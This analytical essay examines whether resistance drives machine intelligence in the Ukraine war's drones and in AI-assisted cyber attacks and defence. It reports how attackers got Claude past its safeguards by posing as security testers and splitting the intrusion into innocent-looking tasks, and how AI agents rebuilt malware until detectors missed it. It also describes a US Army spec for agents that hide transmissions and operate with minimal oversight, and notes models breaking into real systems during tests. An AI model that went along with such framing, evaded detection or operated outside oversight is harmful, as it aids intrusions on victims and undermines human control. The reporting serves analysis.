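Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after the pilot loses contact with it. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 was one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN that prevents an enemy who captures the drone from using its targeting software. The pilot then flies the drone to the target area by radio, watching an enlarged part of the picture in one corner of the screen. The screen also shows the signal-to-noise ratio, which falls to around zero or below when jamming is heavy.

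When the pilot sees a target and switches on the lock, the software takes over and steers the drone towards the chosen point. The pilot can still nudge it towards thinner armour while the link works, but the drone will carry on without the pilot if the link fails.

With a module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around a target, such as a moving truck. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame, while another controls the drone's flight. A neural network, a program that has learned from examples, keeps redrawing the truck's outline as it moves.

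All of this depends on the drone locking onto its target before it comes within range of the jammer. Early software could recognise targets from only about 300 metres, roughly the range of a portable jammer, so the pilot had almost no time to lock on. By early 2025 the recognition range averaged about a kilometre in combat, according to CSIS, and reached up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and can lock on from one kilometre has 35 seconds to do so before it comes within 300 metres of the jammer.

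This is a narrow sort of intelligence, because the pilot finds the target and decides to attack it, while the software follows one object for less than a minute. The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing Russian attack drone, began with an even more basic version, not much more sophisticated than the German torpedo that turned towards the louder side. Bondar (2026) explained in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the drone's standard homing system follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognising whether it is a tank or a tractor.

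### How much did guidance improve the hit rate?

According to Bondar's March 2025 estimate, the one most often quoted, the share of strikes that succeeded rose from around 10–20% to around 70–80% with autonomous navigation, and one or two drones could do what had previously taken eight or nine.

The estimate comes from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several people from different organisations agreed on the success rates, but CSIS had no results from a trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. Manufacturers benefit from a high estimate, and soldiers are more likely to remember strikes that worked.

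The number of drones per target is probably the same estimate restated, not separate evidence for it. If each drone succeeds with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones on average for each success. Eight or nine drones correspond to a success rate of 11 to 12.5%, and a rate of 70 to 80% corresponds to about 1.3 or 1.4 drones. The stated gain is three to four times, although the midpoints of the two ranges, 15% and 75%, differ by a factor of five. A highly skilled pilot who already succeeded 30–50% of the time would improve by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7. Success did not always mean destroying the target, because the software could reliably hit a tank but not a particular weak spot on it.

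Later evidence suggests a gain, but probably a smaller one than the estimate. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, said in 2025 that the company's module made FPV drones two to three times as effective, according to dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases…* Starting from 15%, that would give a success rate of 30 to 45%. Azhnyuk sells these modules and was one of the people Bondar interviewed, yet his figure is lower than the estimate. A rate of 70 to 80% is also hard to reconcile with what the Ukrainian technicians said in late 2025, that AI-guided weapons were less accurate than a skilled pilot. A twofold or threefold gain seems more believable than a fivefold one, though the figure comes from a seller.

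CSIS listed three problems besides jamming that the software solved: pilots' mistakes, hills and buildings that block radio waves, and moving targets. Video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour moves 33 to 50 metres. Software on the drone avoids that delay. It also shortens training, since new pilots can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. An army that never faced jamming would still have good reasons to buy the software, so mission demands explain part of whatever gain there was.

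The low price makes the decision easier. The Fourth Law's module, which contains a camera and a small computer, cost about $50 to $100 in early 2025, while FPV drones generally cost several hundred dollars. A module that doubles a drone's hit rate lowers the cost per hit as long as it costs less than the drone. This module adds only a fraction of the drone's price, whereas the adaptive seeker in the earlier sortie example doubled the price of the weapon. Older drones may also need a digital camera in place of an analogue one, and fitting one competing kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month.

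It is harder to tell how many drones have such modules. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it produced that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still thought that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not arrived. By July 2026, Axe was reporting that small FPV drones had used AI targeting on a large scale since 2025, and that "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front, had followed in spring 2026. Ukraine makes millions of small FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones each year. There seems to be no published figure for the share that carried AI guidance in 2026, but it was well above the 0.5% of 2024.

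Russia may have gone further with at least one model. Bondar found that every mass-produced version of the Molniya had basic AI functions, and cited a report of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025.

### Cables

Jamming does not affect drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind them as they fly. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture, which stays clear until impact.

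Both armies were using cable-guided drones by early 2025. Their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard has since risen from about a fifth to 70%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Other Ukrainian units may have chosen differently, but the National Guard is a large organisation under heavy jamming, and it mostly chose cable more than a year after cheap guidance modules had gone into serial production.

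The figures do not show that the National Guard tried AI guidance and gave it up. If it had, that would be stronger evidence against the weak version of the argument. Many of the drones that the cable replaced were probably ordinary radio-controlled ones. A guidance module can also be fitted to a cable-guided drone, so the 70% does not rule out some onboard intelligence, although the cable removes the most urgent reason for it.

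Cables also have drawbacks. A drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and a longer cable weighs more, which leaves less capacity for explosives and drains the battery faster. The cable can also snag or break. Each drone still needs a trained pilot within a cable's length of the target, and pilots have themselves become prime targets, as Kramer (2026) observed in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

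### Finding the way without satellites

Jammers also drown the satellite signals that long-range weapons use for navigation. Ukraine and Russia responded to this in quite different ways.

Ukrainian drones have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border to reach targets deep inside Russia. Some now navigate by sight. Before launch, planners load satellite images and terrain data into an onboard computer, which locates the drone by comparing them with the camera's images. A route often has more than 1,000 waypoints, chosen to avoid air defences. Between landmarks, a drone can estimate its movement from how the ground shifts between frames, a technique called visual odometry. Small errors add up, so the drone has to correct its position whenever it recognises a landmark. Navigating by sight is harder from higher up because the ground looks more uniform. Skydio's version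 originally worked only below 30 metres, but its engineers extended this to 300. Fog, snow and darkness can also make a landscape harder to recognise.

Image-based navigation requires much more perception than cruise control does, but people still supply a lot of the intelligence. The Lyutyi is a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries. When CSIS examined it, the drone flew only parts of its route by itself, and an operator steered most of the final approach. One operator described minute-by-minute mission plans of 15 to 20 pages, prepared by analysts he did not know.

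Russia kept satellite navigation for its glide bombs and protected it with better antennas, known as Kometa, which have several receiving elements. Noise from a jammer reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and the electronics combine the signals so that noise from that direction largely cancels out. An antenna with n elements can generally cancel noise from up to n − 1 directions, so the defender needs more jammers to overcome an antenna with more elements. Russia had begun replacing four-element antennas with eight-element ones by March 2024, and 12-element ones had appeared in its bombs by April 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence says a 16-element version is now in mass production, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

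Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty looked for the effect by counting craters in satellite images. They assumed that a well-aimed bomb is less likely than a stray one to land in an open field. Near Selydove, in an image from June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside the fields, 1.3 times the 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. On part of the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

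Texty attributed the improvement to the antennas. The journalists acknowledged that their method was indirect, because they did not know where the Russians were aiming. The two areas were also on different parts of the front, so different kinds of target could explain some of the difference. The ratio fell a little between May and July 2026, and the journalists suggested that Ukraine's jammers might be adapting.

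If Texty is right, jamming led to a better weapon that is hardly more intelligent. The antenna adjusts to the direction of a jammer that its designers knew nothing about, but the bomb still flies to the coordinates somebody gave it, whether the building there is occupied or empty. Going from four antenna elements to 16 adds hardware and some computing, but it doesn't enable the bomb to perceive its target.

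### Drones that choose their own targets

Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely" used a drone in combat that can find targets nobody has marked for it, an ability that neither a cable nor a better antenna can provide. The drone, called the V2U, carries up to three kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres.

The best evidence comes from the wreckage of V2U drones, which Ukrainian specialists examined. The drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have reached them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough for image recognition, and reportedly ran a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available object-recognition program. A drone would have little use for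 a program that recognises vehicles if it were only flying to fixed coordinates.

The evidence from the drones' behaviour is weaker. In one reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar took this as a sign that they had chosen the target as a group. However, V2Us still carried modems a month or two later, so an operator might have ordered the change. Observers have also seen six or seven V2Us with distinctive wing markings flying at staggered heights, and regrouping after air defences hit one of them. Bondar suggested that the drones recognise one another by these markings, but said this was an inference.

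Bondar described the overall result as "functional independence at the tactical edge", not comprehensive autonomy. Without help, a drone at the front can complete a small task such as finding and hitting a vehicle in a given area. People still decide which area matters and when to attack it, and no machine manages the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike.

The Molniya strike that killed three civilians at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026 fits this description, since the software made only the final choice of target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and so never reached the propane tanks. It exploded against a wall instead. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that it was "a preprogrammed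 tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

There is good evidence that the drone had no pilot. Meduza noted that it was one of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian officials said its computer was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used to stay on course and the code that listed the types of target it should attack. The journalists photographed computers from two other drones that had failed to explode, but the published report did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians, so readers have to rely on the Ukrainian investigators' account of it.

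Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type. Bondar's report in April had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so the claim depends on what counts as documented, and perhaps on whether those casualties were deaths or injuries. The strike was probably not the first time a drone had killed someone without a human in the loop. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers.

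Such drones were still unusual in mid-2026. That June, Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called cheap drones that find their own targets "the next step", according to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*. Russia had been testing them over Zaporizhzhia since May, and on 3 July *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described their use there as widespread. Finding a suitable computer in a drone does not always prove that the drone finds its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence also found an Nvidia Jetson in a Geran-2, Russia's version of an Iranian long-range attack drone, but UNITED24 Media reported only that experts believed it could recognise targets and guide the final approach.

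Misidentification is the most serious limit on these weapons. Being able to recognise a propane tank does not enable a program to determine who is standing next to it or whether the tank is a lawful target. A pilot can make the same mistake, but with a working video link can also see a crowd and turn the drone away.

### Interceptors and decoys

Jamming is useless against a drone that neither sends nor receives anything, and detectors that listen for radio signals may give no warning of it, as Zakharchenko pointed out. Defenders can still shoot it down or ram it with another drone. Ukrainian units first intercepted AI-equipped Molniyas, which are immune to jamming, near Zaporizhzhia in late June 2026, using small drones that chase other drones, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

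Ukraine also listens for drone engines with a network called Zvook, which uses microphones and curved mirrors to detect low-flying drones up to 4.8 kilometres away. Each station costs about $500. A neural network distinguishes the drones from cars and birds and tells one type from another. When Russia introduces a new type, the Ukrainian team needs about a week to record enough examples, then retrains the software and updates all the stations remotely. Zvook is a good example of resistance making a machine more skilled, though people still do the adapting.

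Interceptors gave Russia a reason to make its drones faster. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) described the air war of 2026 as a contest between Ukraine's interceptors and Russia's growing attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones. By late September, Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jet drones. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said captured documents showed how much Russia planned to spend on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, which Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, put at $12 billion. If the documents are genuine, Russia plans to spend heavily on speed and numbers. Some of these drones may also carry better software, but their speed would make them harder to intercept even without it.

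Both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery and camouflage, which can confuse recognition software as well as people. CSIS listed decoys among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, but also said AI had detected some that deceive the human eye. The result depends on which decoys the software has encountered before. Ukraine's defence ministry tests recognition programs on images of tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, and developers retrain their models as Russian methods change.

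This part of the contest fits the argument most closely. Each new decoy creates a need for better perception, which then creates a need for more convincing decoys. Little of the learning happens in the weapon, however. Ukrainian companies prefer small models that run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly, so a drone over the battlefield uses a model that engineers trained the previous week or month.

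### When did jamming lead to more intelligence?

Axe argued in July 2026 that AI guidance had largely solved the problem of jamming. Two months later, news came that the National Guard had moved most of its drones to cables. Both reports can be true if the choice between AI and cables depends on distance. A few kilometres from the front, a cable adds some weight but gives the pilot a perfect link. A drone hunting supply trucks 100 kilometres behind the front cannot trail a cable that far, so it needs either a radio link that survives jamming or software that can finish the attack. Jamming often led to cables, but it led to more onboard intelligence when drones also had to fly long distances.

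The way to overcome jamming also depended on the target. A bomb can hit a building using good satellite navigation alone, but a moving truck will have left its coordinates by the time the weapon arrives. Russia could therefore restore the accuracy of its bombs with antennas, while Ukraine needed image recognition to attack convoys under jamming.

Intelligence also had to be cheap. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company with close ties to the state, presented plans for an uncrewed aircraft that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no evidence that it ever reached the front, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The Molniya used in Ukraine was first built in volunteers' garage workshops, with a foam and plywood body and an initial price of around $300. In one month, Russia reportedly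 launched 2,200 Molniya-2s but only about 400 Lancets, a more refined attack drone that costs about $50,000.

So far the war supports the weak version of the argument, though armies bought machine intelligence mainly where nothing simpler could do the job. It offers little support for the strong version. The software that spread most widely did one thing well, such as following a truck or matching a landscape to a map, and most of the more ambitious systems did not get past the design stage.

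## What does machine intelligence add to cyber attack?

In Ukraine, people did most of the adapting, but AI agents have begun to do some of this work in attacks on computer networks. Adapting such an attack means changing a program, and AI models have become good at writing programs. How much attackers gain depends on how well their targets are defended, and many are defended badly.

### Malware that changes its form

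The antivirus programs of the late 1980s looked for signatures, strings of bytes that occur in one virus and in no ordinary program. Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus with a different key in each copy, which left only a short decrypting routine unchanged. When antivirus companies wrote signatures for the routine, virus writers began varying it too. In the early 1990s a Bulgarian programmer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a module that other people could attach to their own viruses to rewrite the routine in every copy.

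The virus needed no intelligence to do any of this, because it swapped instructions for equivalent ones more or less at random. A routine with 20 places where either of two instructions will work has 2^20 forms, or about a million, which is too many for a list of signatures.

Detectors had to improve more. Antivirus programs began to run suspicious files in a simulated computer until any virus inside decrypted itself, then searched the decrypted code for signatures. In the mid-1990s researchers at IBM trained a neural network to recognise viruses that infect the part of a disk a computer reads when it starts, including ones not yet catalogued. Later products learned from millions of files. Even so, in 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian company, got malware past a learned detector by adding strings of text from a video game to the file.

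So the detectors became more intelligent while the malware mostly became more random, much like the two players in matching pennies.

Detection was a bigger problem for spies, because they built their own tools and wanted to keep using them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes how spies usually relied on a toolkit until defenders learned to detect it, and then needed skilled labour to build another.

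### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

Attackers begin an intrusion by choosing a target, mapping its computers and looking for a weakness. They get in by exploiting a vulnerability, using a stolen password or tricking an employee. They collect more passwords from the first machine and move on to other machines. Finally they copy the data they want or damage something, and often leave themselves a way back in.

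Programs have scanned networks for decades. It is harder to automate working out what an unfamiliar network contains and which systems each stolen password opens, because every network is different and a programmer can't write the steps in advance. Machine intelligence should help most with these tasks.

The fullest public account of an AI-run intrusion is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

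The attackers had built a software framework that split an attack into small tasks, gave them to copies of the model and tracked the results. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also got past the model's training against harmful requests by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. They mostly used standard open-source tools that any security tester could download.

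Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The division of labour was roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and started the campaign |
| Mapping networks | Nearly everything, on several targets at once | Gave general directions |
| Getting in | Found vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested code to use them | Approved the break-in |
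| Spreading | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Everything | Passed continuing access to other teams |

In one break-in, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At two minutes of attention per hour, one operator could in principle supervise about 30 such break-ins at once, as with the ground vehicles that need help only occasionally. This large saving in labour depends on software that can work for an hour or more without help in a network it has never encountered.

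The model also made mistakes that a competent human hacker would be unlikely to make. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The estimate of 80 to 90% is less certain than the list of stages. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several a second, but did not explain how it weighed one kind of work against another. The company could also see only what the attackers did with Claude, so the model's true share was lower if they did other work by hand or with other software. It is also unclear whether the model was better than a human team or only cheaper, because there is no success rate for similar campaigns run by people to compare with its handful of intrusions in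 30 attempts.

### State espionage in 2026

In its 2026 report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic said the way of working first seen in the Chinese campaign had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

One case closely matches the argument that resistance rewards intelligence. A Russian espionage group was attacking governments, embassies and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic thought its activity consistent with that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified, rebuilt and retested the malware until no product detected it. They then placed the new version on a server, ready for use. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents'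 instructions.

Dark Avenger's module made random changes whether or not anyone had detected the virus, whereas the Russian group's agents responded to a particular detection and did work that had previously required a programmer. As with the drones in Ukraine, most of the intelligence was used to develop the weapon rather than built into it, but this time much of the development was automated.

Anthropic concluded that attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders could produce them. But the agents could test their malware only against products the group had access to, and Anthropic's warning applies to defences that rely on static detections alone. A defender who watches for unusual network behaviour might still notice the intruder after the malware gets in.

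The same group also sought drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. An AI-assisted intrusion may have helped Russia with the image recognition that jamming had made valuable.

### What the US Army wants

The spies in these cases used a commercial model that its maker was trying to keep from them. The US Army has asked industry for its own agents. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) reported on documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme of Army Cyber Command, which defends the army's networks and attacks its opponents' networks. The documents call for agents that navigate networks autonomously and "neutralize" the targets they identify. Biddle says soldiers at computers have done most of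 this work until now.

Markovic (2026), summarising Biddle's findings in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, reports that a document answering contractors' questions describes the programme as mainly for offensive missions. Operators would set triggers that determine what the agent attacks and where. The agent would report back as little as possible, hide any transmission it had to make, and delete itself afterwards, preferably before the victim noticed. In one scenario from the army's slides, it arrives on a laptop, finds other devices on the network and makes copies of itself suited to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

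Much less than this is known to exist. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the programme's progress through public records. The command's technology centre and a non-profit partner held an event for industry in June, received 65 proposals, heard five companies present theirs in early October, and chose one on 8 October. They did not name the company. The slides had planned a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after work began, which implied a start in late May. There was still no contract by mid-October, so the prototype had probably been delayed. Markovic reported on 20 October that it was not known whether the programme had produced a working tool.

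DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* describes agents that search for intruders in the Pentagon's own network. In the article, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that humans were still responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose" to take risks by themselves.

ECHOTRIBBLE is therefore good evidence of what an armed force wants, but no evidence of what such agents can do. The stated requirements resemble the reasons for putting AI in drones. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work in networks that are contested or air-gapped (not connected to the internet). An air gap cuts the agent off from its operator much as jamming cuts off a drone. On a connected network, every message the agent sends its operator gives defenders another chance to detect it.

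These reasons support autonomy more directly than they support intelligence. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, crossed an air gap on USB sticks and ran without an operator. It followed fixed rules, which its makers could write because they knew the plant's equipment in great detail. An agent that could study an unfamiliar network after arriving would require much less advance knowledge. Like the jammed devices that Kott described, it would also have to do its own computing. The army wants the agent to be lightweight, and a model small enough to hide on a tablet is likely to be much less capable than the models in the espionage cases.

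Experts who spoke to Biddle worried that such agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. Some models have already broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Commanders cannot stop an agent they cannot contact, so the army may yet prefer more control to more stealth.

### Faster and cheaper attacks

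If machine intelligence helps attackers this much, attacks should have increased, but for most of 2026 there was little evidence that they had. As late as 3 November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed to a surge in vulnerabilities found by software companies, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

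Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The two statements are compatible if attackers were using AI mostly to exploit old weaknesses rather than newly found ones. Organisations also take time to discover and report an intrusion, so some of the autumn's attacks may not have been known about at the start of November.

The NCSC's description of these attacks supports the first explanation. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were combining freely available frameworks with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks searched faster and more exhaustively than people working without such tools, adjusted at once after a failure and cost little to run. But they exploited no new weaknesses and gave a typical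 attacker "no new capability". They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The framework that most worried the NCSC was ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer released in the summer of 2026 for authorised testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In one case attackers got into a backup service and used it to reach the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The engineer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet.

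ARTEX works with any language model, so attackers could have connected it to the most capable one they could get. In the installations that analysts examined, they mostly chose DeepSeek Flash, a family of Chinese models that are fairly capable, cheap and apparently help with anything presented as a security test. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reported that spies and criminals both used ARTEX heavily.

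In December a second notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), called ARTEX one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean language models in general, including cheap ones, so the title does not prove the strong version of the argument.

For most attackers in 2026, the gain from AI was labour. A password left in a public file is easy to use, but a person has to search a great many files to find it. An agent can do this all day for very little money. After reviewing 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that how well attackers organised the models' work, rather than their technical skill, now separated the dangerous ones from the rest.

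### New vulnerabilities

A zero-day is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about, so called because they have had zero days to patch it. Finding zero-days used to require rare expertise, and they are the best evidence that machine intelligence can give attackers more than cheap labour.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without help. The company first gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before others had similar models. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The effect on patching was visible by the autumn, when Richard Horne, the head of the British NCSC, said that the maintainers of the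 Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

Attackers have also found zero-days with weaker models. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that kept agents searching for flaws around the clock. The agents took apart the software of network equipment, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tested it on a copy in the group's laboratory. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and broke into at least four sites. None of the report's cyber cases involved a Mythos-class model.

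The NCSC, by contrast, saw nothing new in the autumn's attacks. It was summarising incidents that involved ready-made frameworks, while Anthropic chose its cases because they were unusual. Novel attacks therefore do happen, but they appear to be a small part of the total.

One reason is that defenders had the best tool first and have patched many of the flaws it found. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed the update. This requires speed more than originality. Many attackers don't need to do this, because so many systems have old flaws that nobody has fixed.

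### Hard targets and easy ones

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that help to explain when a better model is useful. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion, but it struggled to break into a hardened network with active defenders.

A calculation with invented figures shows why active defence makes such a difference. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, and a cheap model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and an expensive one 99% of the time. If nobody is watching the network, an agent can retry each step until it works. The cheap model then needs about 36 tries on average and the expensive one about 32, so there is little reason to pay more.

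If each failed try has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, the chance of completing one step undetected is p / (p + 0.5(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a try succeeds. This is 94.7% for the cheap model and 99.5% for the expensive one. The cheap model therefore completes all 32 steps 18% of the time, and the expensive one 85%. An attacker would gain by paying up to almost five times as much per attack for the better model.

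On these assumptions, attackers can make up for a less intelligent model by trying repeatedly when failed attempts have no consequences, but not when defenders notice the failures. The NCSC detected noise in the autumn, as one would expect if cheap models were making many failed attempts, but this noise did not protect organisations that were not monitoring for it.

An attacker's need for a more intelligent model also depends on whether it can choose another target. A criminal who wants any company's customer records can give up on a well-defended company and try the next. Stronger defences at one company may therefore only send the attacker elsewhere, without giving anyone a reason to buy a better model. An intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's files cannot switch targets, and neither can an army that has to disable a particular air-defence network. Military attackers should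 therefore have a stronger incentive than criminals to use more intelligent models, although even they will start with a stolen password if one works.

The cases from 2026 mostly fit this pattern. Attackers used large numbers of cheap models against badly defended organisations, and used AI in more elaborate ways in response to defences. The Russian group's agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected, and the Chinese-speaking group concentrated its research on a major security product and on the equipment that protects the edge of a network. A partial exception is that ARTEX was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission, which one might have expected to be a hard target.

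Some criminals, as well as states, want the strongest AI models. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The group had previously made its money by breaking into hotel-booking and financial platforms.

On balance, weak defences explain most of the AI-assisted attacks of 2026 better than strong ones do. Intelligence helps attackers more when defences are strong, but most targets have been too weakly defended for this to matter. That may change as organisations install the patches that AI has made possible and easy ways in become rarer, or as better models become cheaper, whatever defenders do. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was already describing such a change in December, so the difficulty that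 Mythos Preview had with a defended network may not last.

Attackers who meet stronger defences will have options other than a more capable model. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that if both sides have comparable tools for finding vulnerabilities, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills and insiders. Bribing an employee, like flying a drone on a cable, gets around the defence without making the weapon more intelligent.

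## Can a cyber defence that learns keep up?

After security products detected a Russian espionage group's malware in 2026, the group's AI agents kept rebuilding it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders who need people to write each new countermeasure will struggle against such an attacker. Armed forces and governments have therefore been trying to build adaptive defences. Some automated systems now find and repair software flaws fairly well, but fighting an intruder inside a network that people are using has proved much harder.

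### An agent for a vehicle without a radio link

A NATO research group drew up an early and detailed plan for an adaptive defence. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (2019), Kott, Théron and colleagues described a software agent that would run on a military vehicle, ship or drone and fight malware there. They did not expect it to keep malware out in most cases, and cited US government auditors, who had reported that nearly all the major weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could endanger their missions.

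In the group's example, a mechanic connects an infected test computer to a parked army vehicle. Malware copies itself to the computer that controls the driving, then looks for the one that handles orders and reports. The vehicle can still contact headquarters, and technicians eventually clean it. The group also designed the agent for cases where the vehicle is on a mission and jamming has cut its radio link.

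The agent starts with sensing. It reads network traffic, changes to files and its own internal state, and compares them with stored patterns of normal and abnormal operation. The malware has to find the order-handling computer, so it probes the vehicle's network for openings. A driving computer would not normally do that, so the agent registers a problem. It still has to infer the cause, which could be malware, a fault or a test program the mechanic forgot to remove.

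The agent then plans its response from a set of possible actions, such as deleting a suspicious file, running it in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer), or creating a false password file that triggers an alarm when opened. It combines these actions into several plans and ranks them by cost, delay and risk. Restarting the driving computer might remove the malware, for example, but would be a poor choice on a mountain road. The rules of engagement also allow the agent to take destructive actions only on its own computer.

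When collaborating, the agent would normally ask headquarters for advice, but without a link it can consult only the agents on the vehicle's other computers. It warns them about the probing, and the agent on the radio's computer begins to reject configuration changes made without special privileges. In the group's example, this prevents the malware from taking over the radio.

The agent then acts, checking after each step whether it was completed and had the intended effect. By now the malware has changed a configuration file on the order-handling computer. If deleting one copy of the malware does not stop the probing, the agent has to revise its plan. Eventually the agents isolate their computers from the shared network and start recovery. No technician is available to finish the recovery, so they may have to keep the vehicle running without some of its functions.

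The agent learns by comparing what happened with its goals and updating its stored knowledge. The group considered case-based reasoning, in which the agent finds the most similar past incident and adapts the response that worked. It also considered a neural network that predicts how good the result of each possible action will be.

### Why hostile malware makes the design harder

Kott and colleagues expected enemy malware to search for the agent and destroy it. The agent would therefore have to hide, protect itself and make plans that would not be obvious to an adversary. It would also have to learn on board, because the enemy's malware changes quickly and an isolated vehicle cannot receive updates.

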